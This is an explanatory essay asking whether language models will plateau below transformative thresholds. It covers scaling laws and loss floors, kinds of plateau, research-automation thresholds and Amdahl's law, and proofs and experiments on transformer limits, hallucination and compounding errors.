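# Will language models reach a performance ceiling before they can do transformative work?

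## What a ceiling is and what a threshold is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions, write software and, with access to a computer, carry out tasks of many steps. Developers have improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means using more computation, more data and bigger networks, and people have long disagreed about how far that can go. Suppose each new version of a model costs more than the last but is no better at writing code, designing experiments or interpreting results. What happens next depends on the level the models have reached. If they are good enough to automate AI research, the halt may be short, because they can work on whatever caused it. Otherwise, people have to find the next advance themselves, though with better tools than they used to have.

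A ceiling is the highest performance that the current approach can reach on a given kind of task, whatever the reason for the limit. A threshold is the performance that a system needs before a given task or effect becomes possible. The claim that LLMs will plateau is only about a ceiling. If true, it could be decisive or unimportant, depending on whether the ceiling is below the thresholds that people care about or far above them.

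### How the current approach works

A neural network passes numbers through many layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine the network's output. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the output with the right answer and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. Most leading models share one network design, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey with over 100 independent experts on its writing team. The transformer's characteristic part is a mechanism called attention, which helps the network draw on the most relevant parts of its input.

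In pre-training, the first stage of training, software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network learns to give a probability to every token that might come next. Its error on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually followed. The loss is the average of these errors, measured in nats. The error is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 2.3 nats if it gave one tenth, and zero if it was certain.

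Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts tasks, and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model r1: it took its earlier model v3, set it hard problems, and trained it to do more of what had led to right answers and less of what had led to wrong ones. The target here is success, whereas in pre-training it is agreement with existing text. One might expect a model that only imitates text to stay below the people who wrote it, and reinforcement learning removes that particular reason for a ceiling. (The expectation isn't safe even for imitation. Carlini mentions chess research in which models that trained only on games up to a low skill level went on to play better than any game in their training data.)

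A developer can also use more computation on each task after training has ended. This inference compute lets the model write out long reasoning before it answers, or attempt the task repeatedly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came mostly from larger models, more data and more computation in initial training (pre-training), but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from inference compute and later training (post-training).

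Finally, performance depends on the tools around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a working system as a model plus a harness, which is the ordinary computer code around the model. The harness composes the prompts, calls external tools, tracks the state of the task, feeds the results back to the model and repeats the cycle until the task is complete. Observed performance is that of the whole system, so a better harness can raise it without any change to the model.

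Each of these layers can improve or stall separately. Pre-training loss could stop falling while reinforcement learning, inference compute and harnesses kept improving performance, so anyone who claims that "scaling has stopped" needs to say which layer they mean.

The current approach, then, is a transformer pre-trained on large amounts of data, then trained by reinforcement learning, and run with long written reasoning and tools. Not everyone draws the boundary there. Van Duijn and colleagues use "LLM" loosely on purpose, sometimes for systems that handle language alone and sometimes for any large transformer that also takes in images, code or tool commands. In the discussion under Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), an essay to which its author added a note in June 2026, one reader pulls apart three claims that often pass for one:

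- The present transformer language model, only bigger, will never become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities.
- A transformer that learns by predicting language will never get there, although a transformer with other data or another objective might.
- No language model with the transformer architecture will get there, although one with a different architecture or training process might.

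The claim about predicting language could be right even if a current system automated AI research next year, because current systems are also trained with reinforcement learning, which is a different objective. Another reader in the same discussion replied that companies were already moving away from the pure transformer. If so, a developer might get past a real limit of the transformer through a design change that outsiders never notice, and people would then argue about whether the limit had existed. Some of the dispute over ceilings is of this kind, and experiments can't resolve it unless people agree on which systems a claim covers before the results come in.

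### The scaling law and its asymptote

Pre-training offers the most exact description of what levelling off means. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, chiefly its weights) and on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They modelled the final loss with a formula that has become the general form of the scaling law:

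L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of many finished training runs. A and B set the size of the two fractions, and the exponents a and b set how quickly the fractions shrink as the model and the data grow. E is the loss that remains when N and D increase without limit.

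Hoffmann and colleagues identify E with the entropy of natural text, that is, its inherent unpredictability. Many places could follow the words "she was born in", and even an ideal predictor can only give each one its correct probability. A/N^a is the extra loss of the best possible transformer with N parameters compared with that ideal predictor. B/D^b is the further loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Both fractions shrink towards zero as N and D grow but never reach it, so the loss approaches E from above. E is the curve's asymptote, usually called the loss floor in a pre-training law.

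Loss approaches its floor slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of roughly 0.3, which means that a tenfold increase in parameters (N) halves the model-size term and a tenfold increase in training tokens (D) halves the data term. Training compute is about 6 × N × D operations, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the compute and halves the distance to the floor. Halving it again takes another factor of a hundred. On a chart with linear axes, the curve looks flat long before it nears its asymptote, even though returns diminish at the same proportional rate throughout.

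We can infer less about a ceiling from E than its place in the formula suggests. Under the theoretical reading, E is a property of the text, and no predictor of any design could go below it. A model at that floor would predict expert writing as well as anything could, so the floor doesn't seem to imply a low ceiling. But the fitted E also includes any error that the particular recipe fails to reduce and another recipe might. The formula can't separate that error from the floor set by the text.

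The fit also becomes less reliable far from its data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that this formula's predictions got worse the further a training run's compute exceeded that of the runs used for the fit. Estimating an asymptote is the extreme case of such extrapolation. The law doesn't cover reinforcement learning or harnesses, and L measures prediction, which is different from doing research.

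### Five things that people call a plateau

A plateau on a chart is a line that has gone flat. At least five different situations can produce one.

The mildest possibility is that one recipe, meaning a particular combination of architecture, data handling, training method and settings, is approaching its asymptote. A developer who then changes the recipe gets a new curve with a new asymptote, and performance starts to rise again. Carlini gives what looks like an example. He recalls that only about six months before he wrote, people were saying that LLMs had levelled off and that nothing better than GPT-4 would come. Then came o1, o3 and r1, which owed their gains to reinforcement learning. Around the same time, by his account, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 turned out only slightly better than GPT-4 on nearly every benchmark, so the earlier recipe seemed to be nearing its limit.

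A limit of the architecture would be more serious, because no choice of data, training method or settings could get a transformer past it. Proposed limits usually start from the fact that a transformer applies a fixed number of layers to each token, which bounds the computation it can do in one step. Carlini thinks models have already partly overcome this limit, since long written reasoning lets them take many steps. He is sceptical of such limits in general because, he argues, nobody has found a law for LLMs comparable to the physics that explains why no tower or hot-air balloon will ever reach the moon. He still expects some fundamental obstacle but says he has no idea what it will be. To establish a limit of the architecture, researchers would need either a proof that covers the system as people use it, or many varied attempts with transformers that all fail at the same place where another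 design succeeds.

Inputs can also run out while the asymptote is still far away. The curve would keep falling with a hundred times more input, but there isn't enough text, chips, electricity or money to supply it. Carlini compares this to NASA, whose funding started at 0.1% of the US federal budget, grew tenfold in three years and then about fourfold in the next four. Within five more years its share of government spending had halved, and it never recovered. People stopped walking on the moon, though it was still physically possible. AI's inputs are still growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running overview of data on the industry, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Any ceiling set by inputs will rise when they become cheaper or when developers learn to get more out of them.

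Sometimes scores stop rising because of the test, even though the models are still improving. If the best models already answer every question correctly, next year's model can't score higher, however much better it is. Errors in the answer key lower the maximum score. If one answer in twenty is wrong, a model that gets every question right will score 95%. A test can also be so hard that weak and strong models alike score zero. In each case, a better test would still distinguish the newer model from the older one.

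The remaining situation is a permanent gap, an ability that the current approach would never acquire even while it keeps improving at other things. In a note of June 2026, Byrnes wrote that he regretted having used the word "plateau" for this. He points out that chess engines show no sign of levelling off, and each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, yet no chess engine is going to take over the world. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, an engine would always score 50%. Byrnes holds that LLMs lack, and will always lack, abilities that transformative AI requires. A rising average over many tasks could hide such a gap, so evidence against one has to come from testing the ability in question.

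These differences explain why two people who both expect a plateau can disagree about much else. Byrnes distinguishes theoretical believers, who think LLMs aren't built right for what transformative AI must do, from empirical believers, who think data or compute will run out before LLMs get there. If the industry had a thousand times more chips, an empirical believer should change her mind, but a theoretical believer would have no reason to.

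### Thresholds of different heights

The best-known threshold, transformative AI, is also the vaguest. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this threshold is defined by effects in the world, an observer could confirm it only late, perhaps only in retrospect. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

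Karnofsky himself found that it left much to judgment and added a more detailed version, which any one of three developments would satisfy:

- AI systems could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- AI systems could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers.
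- A technology that itself centres on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

The condition about scientists concerns what the systems are able to do, and people might well keep working alongside systems that meet it because the combination is faster. Neither version requires human-like breadth. Karnofsky says that a transformative system might lack many human abilities, provided it has enough of the ones that bring about major change. So a permanent gap in ability rules out transformative AI only if every route to it needs the missing ability.

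Forecasters have looked for thresholds that a single company could observe. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts the date of an "automated coder", which it describes as full automation of coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines this threshold as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is easier to picture than "full automation" and arguably a little lower, because a company could prefer to keep the AI while its engineers still did some things better, as long as losing the AI would hurt it more than losing them. The threshold is still hard to observe because, as a reader of the update pointed out, no company has to make the choice.

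The same forecasters also define a much higher threshold, "top-expert-dominating AI", as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. These include visual and spatial tasks, such as designing a complicated mechanical assembly. A system that wrote all of an AI company's software but couldn't do a mechanical engineer's work would count as an automated coder but not as top-expert-dominating AI. The *AI Futures Model* defines superintelligence, a still higher threshold, as a system much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks.

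OpenAI has set itself two goals that work as thresholds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the nearer one, a "research intern", as a system that does clearly specified pieces of research under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced human days. By its own measurements, OpenAI reached this goal in September 2026. The more distant goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) under human supervision. A company could meet this goal with people still involved in the research, so it lies below the level at which the models in the opening example could carry on alone.

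Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of its own research, whichever tasks the AI performs. The advantage of this threshold is that a company can't reach it by automating a lot of work that turns out not to matter. But it is difficult to measure, because someone has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without the AI, and the company may also be hiring more people and spending more on compute.

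Developers also define danger levels, capabilities that oblige them to add safeguards. In biology the level is fairly low, since a model only has to be able to help a novice develop a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give such help. In practice, the threshold was therefore the point at which a developer could no longer rule out the danger, which a model may reach well before it can do the harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI restricted its model Astra to research environments with higher security on the basis of preliminary evidence in August 2026 that the model might have critical capabilities.

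These thresholds can't all be ranked from lowest to highest. Some are clearly higher than others, since an AI that dominates top experts at virtually everything could also do a research intern's job. Others differ in kind, and a system could pass either one first. A ceiling might leave models able to help a novice with a weapon and do an intern's tasks, but unable to replace scientists. It would then be wrong to conclude from the ceiling that AI was harmless, or from the models' dangerous capabilities that automated science was close. Whether language models will plateau before they matter therefore depends on which threshold is meant.

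### Why partial and full automation are far apart

Automation of AI research is the threshold at which small differences in the ceiling would have the largest consequences. The reason is a short formula, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Take a project that consists of many pieces of work, one after the other, and let f be the share of the total time that goes to the pieces AI can do. Suppose the AI does them instantly. The rest still takes its old time, which is 1 − f of the original, so the project as a whole runs faster by a factor of

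1/(1 − f)

The middle columns of the table apply the formula to a project that used to take 100 days. The last column assumes the AI does its share at ten times human speed instead of instantly, so the factor is 1/(1 − f + f/10).

| Share of the work automated | Days left, if the AI is instant | Speed-up, if the AI is instant | Speed-up, if the AI is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2x | 1.8x |
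| 80% | 20 | 5x | 3.6x |
| 90% | 10 | 10x | 5.3x |
| 99% | 1 | 100x | 9.2x |

With instant AI, raising the automated share from zero to 50% doubles the speed, while raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by ten. At 100% the formula divides by zero, which means only that the machines, rather than people, now limit the speed. The large numbers should not be read literally. As the last column shows, an AI that works ten times faster than people can never deliver more than a tenfold speed-up, however much it automates.

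Suppose, for illustration, that half of the time in AI research goes to writing code. A perfect, instant automated coder would then double the pace of research, which is about Anthropic's threshold, but research would not speed up further until AI took over other work too. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 99% automation of AI research and development as its milestone. By the simple formula, that would make research 100 times faster, about fifty times Anthropic's threshold. Forecasts are sensitive to how much partial automation speeds up research. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its predicted date for full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, in significant part because the project now expected smaller speed-ups before full automation.

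Companies automate the easiest tasks first, so the last tenth of tasks probably contains the work that models do worst. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing part of its researchers' effort and to become important bottlenecks. It also names compute as a constraint. If a third of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments to run, even automating every human task makes the project at most three times faster, unless the AI chooses experiments well enough to need fewer of them.

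That last possibility points to the main weakness of the formula, which treats the list of tasks as fixed even though research teams can reorganise. If code and data analysis took almost no time or money, a team might run twenty trials instead of deliberating for a week over one. The part of the work that depends on human judgment would then shrink, even though no AI had learned to exercise that judgment. A team can also run several projects at once, so that some progress while others wait for a person. The factor 1/(1 − f) is therefore an upper limit for a team that works exactly as before, but a team that adapts might exceed it. How far depends on whether cheap labour and compute can substitute for the missing skill.

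The same formula gives the limit that a permanent gap in skills would put on the speed-up. Suppose models built with the current approach never learned the skills behind one tenth of AI research, and nothing could stand in for them. People would still be doing that tenth, and research could go at most ten times faster, however good the models became at the rest. That is five times the pace Anthropic's threshold requires.

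## What mathematical proofs say about the limits of transformers

The best evidence for a permanent gap would be a mathematical proof that no transformer, however large or well trained, can do a certain kind of work. Researchers have proved several limits, but most of these proofs assume something that isn't true of the current approach, usually that the model answers without working anything out first, or that nothing ever corrects its mistakes. Some press reports still treat these limits as proof that AI is about to stop improving.

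### Answering at once

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer performs one round of processing on all the input tokens in parallel. A transformer with 80 layers therefore performs 80 rounds before it outputs a token, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. A longer input gets more total computation but no more rounds.

For some problems, the number of rounds of computation seems to matter. One example is tracking a ball under one of five upturned cups through a list of swaps (cups 2 and 5, then cups 1 and 2, and so on). Anyone who follows the list one swap at a time will find the ball. A network that has to read the whole list in parallel and answer at once could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for about a thousand swaps and twenty for about a million. With this method, a long enough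 list will always need more rounds than the network has layers.

Nobody knows whether a cleverer method could work with a fixed number of rounds. Computer scientists put the question in terms of TC0, a class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Depth means the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1), and their number can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, even with ideal weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that the proof builds a small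 circuit for each part of a layer and joins the circuits together. The number of layers is constant, so the depth of the combined circuit is too.

Following the ball means simulating a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a limited number of states and changes state with each symbol it reads. A transformer that answers at once can't do this for every such machine unless TC0 equals the class NC1, which most computer scientists doubt but haven't ruled out. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC0 equals P, the apparently far larger class of everything a computer can solve in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). The limit on transformers therefore depends on a widely held but unproven conjecture. Experiments fit the conjecture. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently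 Serial Problems* (2024), transformers that had to combine a series of operations without writing anything down mostly scored about 20% on a task with five possible answers, about the same as guessing.

### Writing the steps down

The difficulty with the cups goes away if the model is allowed to write down where the ball is after each swap. Every token it writes becomes part of its input, and the network then runs again from the first layer. Writing a thousand tokens gives it a thousand passes through the layers, and each pass can build on the previous ones. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what a transformer can compute.

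| Written steps, for an input of n tokens | What an idealised transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and probably not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine, including the cups |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and can run any algorithm. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, so t tokens carry out t steps of computation. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out which symbol the machine would read next. It adds up all the past movements to find the machine's current position on the tape, uses attention to find the last token written when the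 machine was at that position, and reads the symbol from that token.

P includes sorting, matrix multiplication and finding the shortest route on a map, so the fixed number of layers does not prevent a model that reasons at length, as current models do, from solving these problems. Merrill and Sabharwal used a simplified form of attention in this construction, but a 2026 proof by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, included in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, shows that transformers with the form of attention used in practice can simulate any Turing machine if the number of written steps is unlimited.

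These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating the theory to trained models a central challenge. There is some evidence, from another architecture, that training can find procedures that extend to longer problems. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that state-space models, which carry a running memory instead of looking back over all the text, learned with the help of an external memory tool to evaluate chains of logical operations on graphs of up to 1,000 nodes. The number of steps may also be impractical. If a task needs n² written steps for an input of n tokens, the model must write 100 million tokens for a 10,000-token input. Merrill and Sabharwal themselves think a polynomial number of steps is likely to be intractable for a large transformer.

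### The argument from counting operations

Varin Sikka and Vishal Sikka reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Hallucination Stations* (2025). They estimate that an LLM performs roughly N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. This amount doesn't depend on the prompt's content. When they ran a small Llama model on 17-token prompts, including a request to explain renewable energy and an algebra problem, they counted 109,243,372,873 operations every time. A model can't correctly complete a task that needs more operations than it performs, except by luck. They conclude that an LLM or an agent built on one will "unavoidably hallucinate" on tasks where the number of operations needed grows with the cube of the input's size or faster, and that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks. In a Polish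 press report titled *AI zderzy się ze ścianą. Udowodnili, że nie może rosnąć w nieskończoność* (roughly, AI will hit a wall and this is proven), Geekweek presented the paper as mathematical evidence against unlimited growth.

The arithmetic is right for a single pass, but a response usually takes many passes. The Llama figure comes to about 6.4 billion operations per token. If the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs at least another 64 trillion operations, nearly 600 times as many as it used on the prompt. Tasks that take cubic time are in P, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's result an idealised transformer can do them if it writes out enough steps.

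Sikka and Sikka discuss reasoning models, but say only that "intuitively" they don't believe these models escape the limit. One of their reasons is that a reasoning model's basic operation is no more complex than that of other language models. But a computer processor also carries out complicated programs by repeating very simple operations. Their better reason is that the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning is far too small for many tasks. Developers can raise that limit, though, so it belongs with the limits on inputs and has little to do with what a transformer can compute.

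Tools weaken the argument further. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, but a model can write a few lines of code and have a processor do them. Sikka and Sikka's example of a task that is too hard to check is the claim that a given route through 20 cities is the shortest. They count about 10^17 possible routes and assume that the checker uses no shortcuts. A textbook method called dynamic programming needs only about 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can manage, and the model only has to write a program that uses it. With many more cities this method also becomes impractical, but human engineers face the same limit. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several LLMs working together can do more than one, and they mention composite systems as a remedy. Their argument is still a good reason not to ask a model for a quick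 answer to a long calculation.

### The proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

Other proofs concern errors that no amount of computation would remove. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat an LLM as any procedure a computer could carry out that gives an output for every input. They suppose a "ground truth" that fixes exactly one correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with the ground truth on at least one input.

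The proof uses a technique called diagonalisation. Suppose we list all the models, at all stages of training, in one row and all possible questions in another. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the row, every model is wrong infinitely often.

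The proof holds for any architecture, data or prompt, but this generality is also why we learn so little from it. The models fail on a "truth" that the proof constructs to contradict them, and there is no reason to think that chemistry or the behaviour of a computer program is like that. The argument applies equally to a pocket calculator, or to a human expert if a computer could in principle reproduce her answers. The proof also doesn't establish how often errors occur. A model could be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still be wrong on only a vanishing share of them, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but they make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this distinction.

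A statistical result by Kalai and Vempala is closer to practice. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the result sets a minimum rate of hallucination for calibrated models, whose stated probabilities match how often things are true. Pre-training for predictive accuracy leads to hallucination, by their account, even if the training data contain no errors. This might happen when, for example, the text never mentions an obscure person's birthday. A model that has to continue the words "she was born on" can then only produce a plausible date.

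But a model doesn't have to continue the sentence. It can say that it doesn't know, or look the date up. Xu and colleagues' framework counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless it is the one correct output. Whether a model learns to abstain depends on how developers score it. Suppose it has a 10% chance of guessing right. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so training will favour guessing. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, guessing averages minus 0.8 points, and training will favour abstaining. Hallucination is therefore unavoidable in a useful sense only for a model that must always answer. For research, it matters more whether a model can tell which of its claims need checking.

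### Do errors compound?

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is associated with an argument that uses only basic probability. His slides for a 2023 debate included one headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that the model produces its output one token at a time, each depending on those before it. If every step has some chance of going wrong, a long enough chain of steps will almost certainly fail. If each step has probability p of being right, the probability that t steps are all right is p^t. A model with 99% reliability per step gets through 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps almost never. With 99.9% reliability, the figure for 100 steps is about 90%.

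Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, spell out the two assumptions behind this formula. Each step must have the same chance of failure regardless of what happened before, and the model must never correct a mistake. The second assumption matters more. Suppose a model errs in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors, for instance by running tests on its code. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, although the model still errs in 1% of steps.

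The same formula also offers a reason for optimism. Solving it for the length of task that a model completes with probability s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% reliability, that length rises to about 690 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,900. The gain from 99% to 99.9% would be barely visible on a test of single steps, and the next gain would be smaller still, yet each makes the achievable task ten times longer. Scores on short questions can therefore look flat while models become able to do much longer tasks. The most direct way for a ceiling on small tasks to limit large ones is for reliability per step to level off. If it stopped at 99.9% and nothing caught the remaining errors, models would still fail more than half the time on tasks longer than about 690 steps.

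Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In every turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Without written reasoning, however, even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

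Errors weren't independent either. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models handled long records better but were just as prone to this effect, which the paper calls self-conditioning. The simple formula is too optimistic on this point, because one error makes the next more likely. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

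Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and other large models failed beyond a handful of additions. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, at a success rate of at least 80%. If errors were independent, that would mean one error in about 540 steps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one in nearly 10,000 for GPT-5. Models of the same general type thus differed almost twentyfold, so the error rate per step is not a constant of the architecture. But the task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues point out that the additions could be done in parallel, so the result doesn't prove that a model could carry out thousands of steps that truly depend on one another.

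### The puzzles that models failed

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran the experiment that did most to suggest a hard limit. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves for n disks, so 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

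Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero on large ones. Close to the size at which they failed, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same size.

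Lawsen (2025), who credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. His most damaging point was that some of the puzzles had no solution. River Crossing is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the original experiment had counted these puzzles as failures by the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also gives this limit. Lawsen also argued that models cut off long lists of moves because of real or supposed limits on output. When he asked for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

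Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, dropping the unsolvable puzzles and the largest towers. Their argument about output limits is stronger than Lawsen's. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens out of a budget of 64,000, and the models typically made a wrong move after about 40 moves rather than stopping early. On tools, the two sides are asking different questions. Shojaee and colleagues excluded code because they wanted to study how models reason unaided, which they compare to a mathematics exam without a calculator. But a ceiling on automated research depends on the system people would actually use, and that system can run code.

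Work published since then suggests that the long puzzles mainly measured accumulated errors. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) tested three reasoning models on eight repetitive tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. The formula for independent errors fitted the results poorly. A formula in which small inaccuracies in attention build up until the model produces a wrong token fitted much better, though not everywhere, and it failed completely in one case. This second formula predicts that accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then drops as tasks get longer, which can look like a sudden collapse of reasoning without being one.

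Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, attacked the problem from the side of correction. They took the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves, and used a fresh call to a model for every single move, with only the information needed for that move. For each move the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers with signs of trouble, such as a broken format. If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, the chance that the right one wins is

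p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each answer is 99% reliable and the system accepts an answer once it leads by four votes, an error gets through about once in 100 million moves. The whole million-move task then succeeds about 99% of the time, using about four answers per move. Without correction, the same reliability per step gives only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. The actual system completed the task without error, using relatively small models that didn't reason at length.

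The benefit of voting depends on where errors are corrected. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely lengthened the tasks their models could complete, but Meyerson and colleagues voted on each step before moving on. Their method also requires that someone divide the task into steps in advance, and that the right answer at each step be more likely than any particular wrong one. Moves in a puzzle meet these conditions, but a decision about which experiment to run next may not, since a model with poor judgement could give the same bad answer every time and voting would then select it.

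One of Apple's results fits none of these explanations well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. That leaves little room for errors to build up. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, and so were rare in the model's training data. If so, the model handles unfamiliar problems poorly, which would matter more for research than trouble with long lists. However, the models date from early 2025, and failures by a few models can't show that every transformer would fail.

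### What a proof would have to cover

Even a proof that covered the system as people use it would have to apply to problems of a specific size to establish a ceiling below the level needed for automated AI research. Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but researchers work on inputs of finite length, and a larger network or a longer chain of reasoning may be enough for any given length. Someone would also have to show that research requires exact solutions to the problems in question, but people have always done science without them. The human brain is also a bounded computer, which makes mistakes in long calculations and relies on paper, colleagues and machines.

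The proofs that come closest to showing a ceiling set a minimum number of written steps for a given problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta mention such proofs for several standard algorithms. If a task that AI research can't avoid needed more steps than anyone could pay for, that would be a real ceiling, at least until someone found a tool that did the same job. So far the results concern abstract problems and simplified attention. They also assume the weights are fixed after training, so they don't address whether a model lacks an ability such as learning from its own work.

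Measurements are more likely than proofs to settle the question. The relevant measure is the rate of uncaught errors on long tasks whose steps nobody has laid out beforehand. If that rate keeps falling with better models and more checking, compounding errors will not keep language models from doing transformative work. If the rate stops falling while most month-long research projects still fail, however much developers spend on reasoning and verification, that would be evidence of a ceiling below transformative work.

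## Pre-training experiments on the lowest reachable loss

Pre-training loss is the only measure for which researchers have estimated a numerical limit, called the loss floor, E. Every estimate of it is an extrapolation. Since 2025, researchers have also estimated floors for a fixed amount of text, and better training methods have brought losses below the limits that earlier methods seemed to imply. These experiments are small, though, and they are better evidence of how badly current training methods use scarce text than of where language models will stop improving.

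### How researchers read a floor off a curve

Researchers estimate the floor together with the scaling law's other four constants. An optimisation program adjusts all five until the predicted losses are as close as possible to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues arrived at

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

and so at a floor of 1.69 nats per token. They also used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and people often call the formula the Chinchilla law.

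Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants fitted the data poorly. They worked from a published chart, recovering 240 training runs from the position and colour of the dots. Their own fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37

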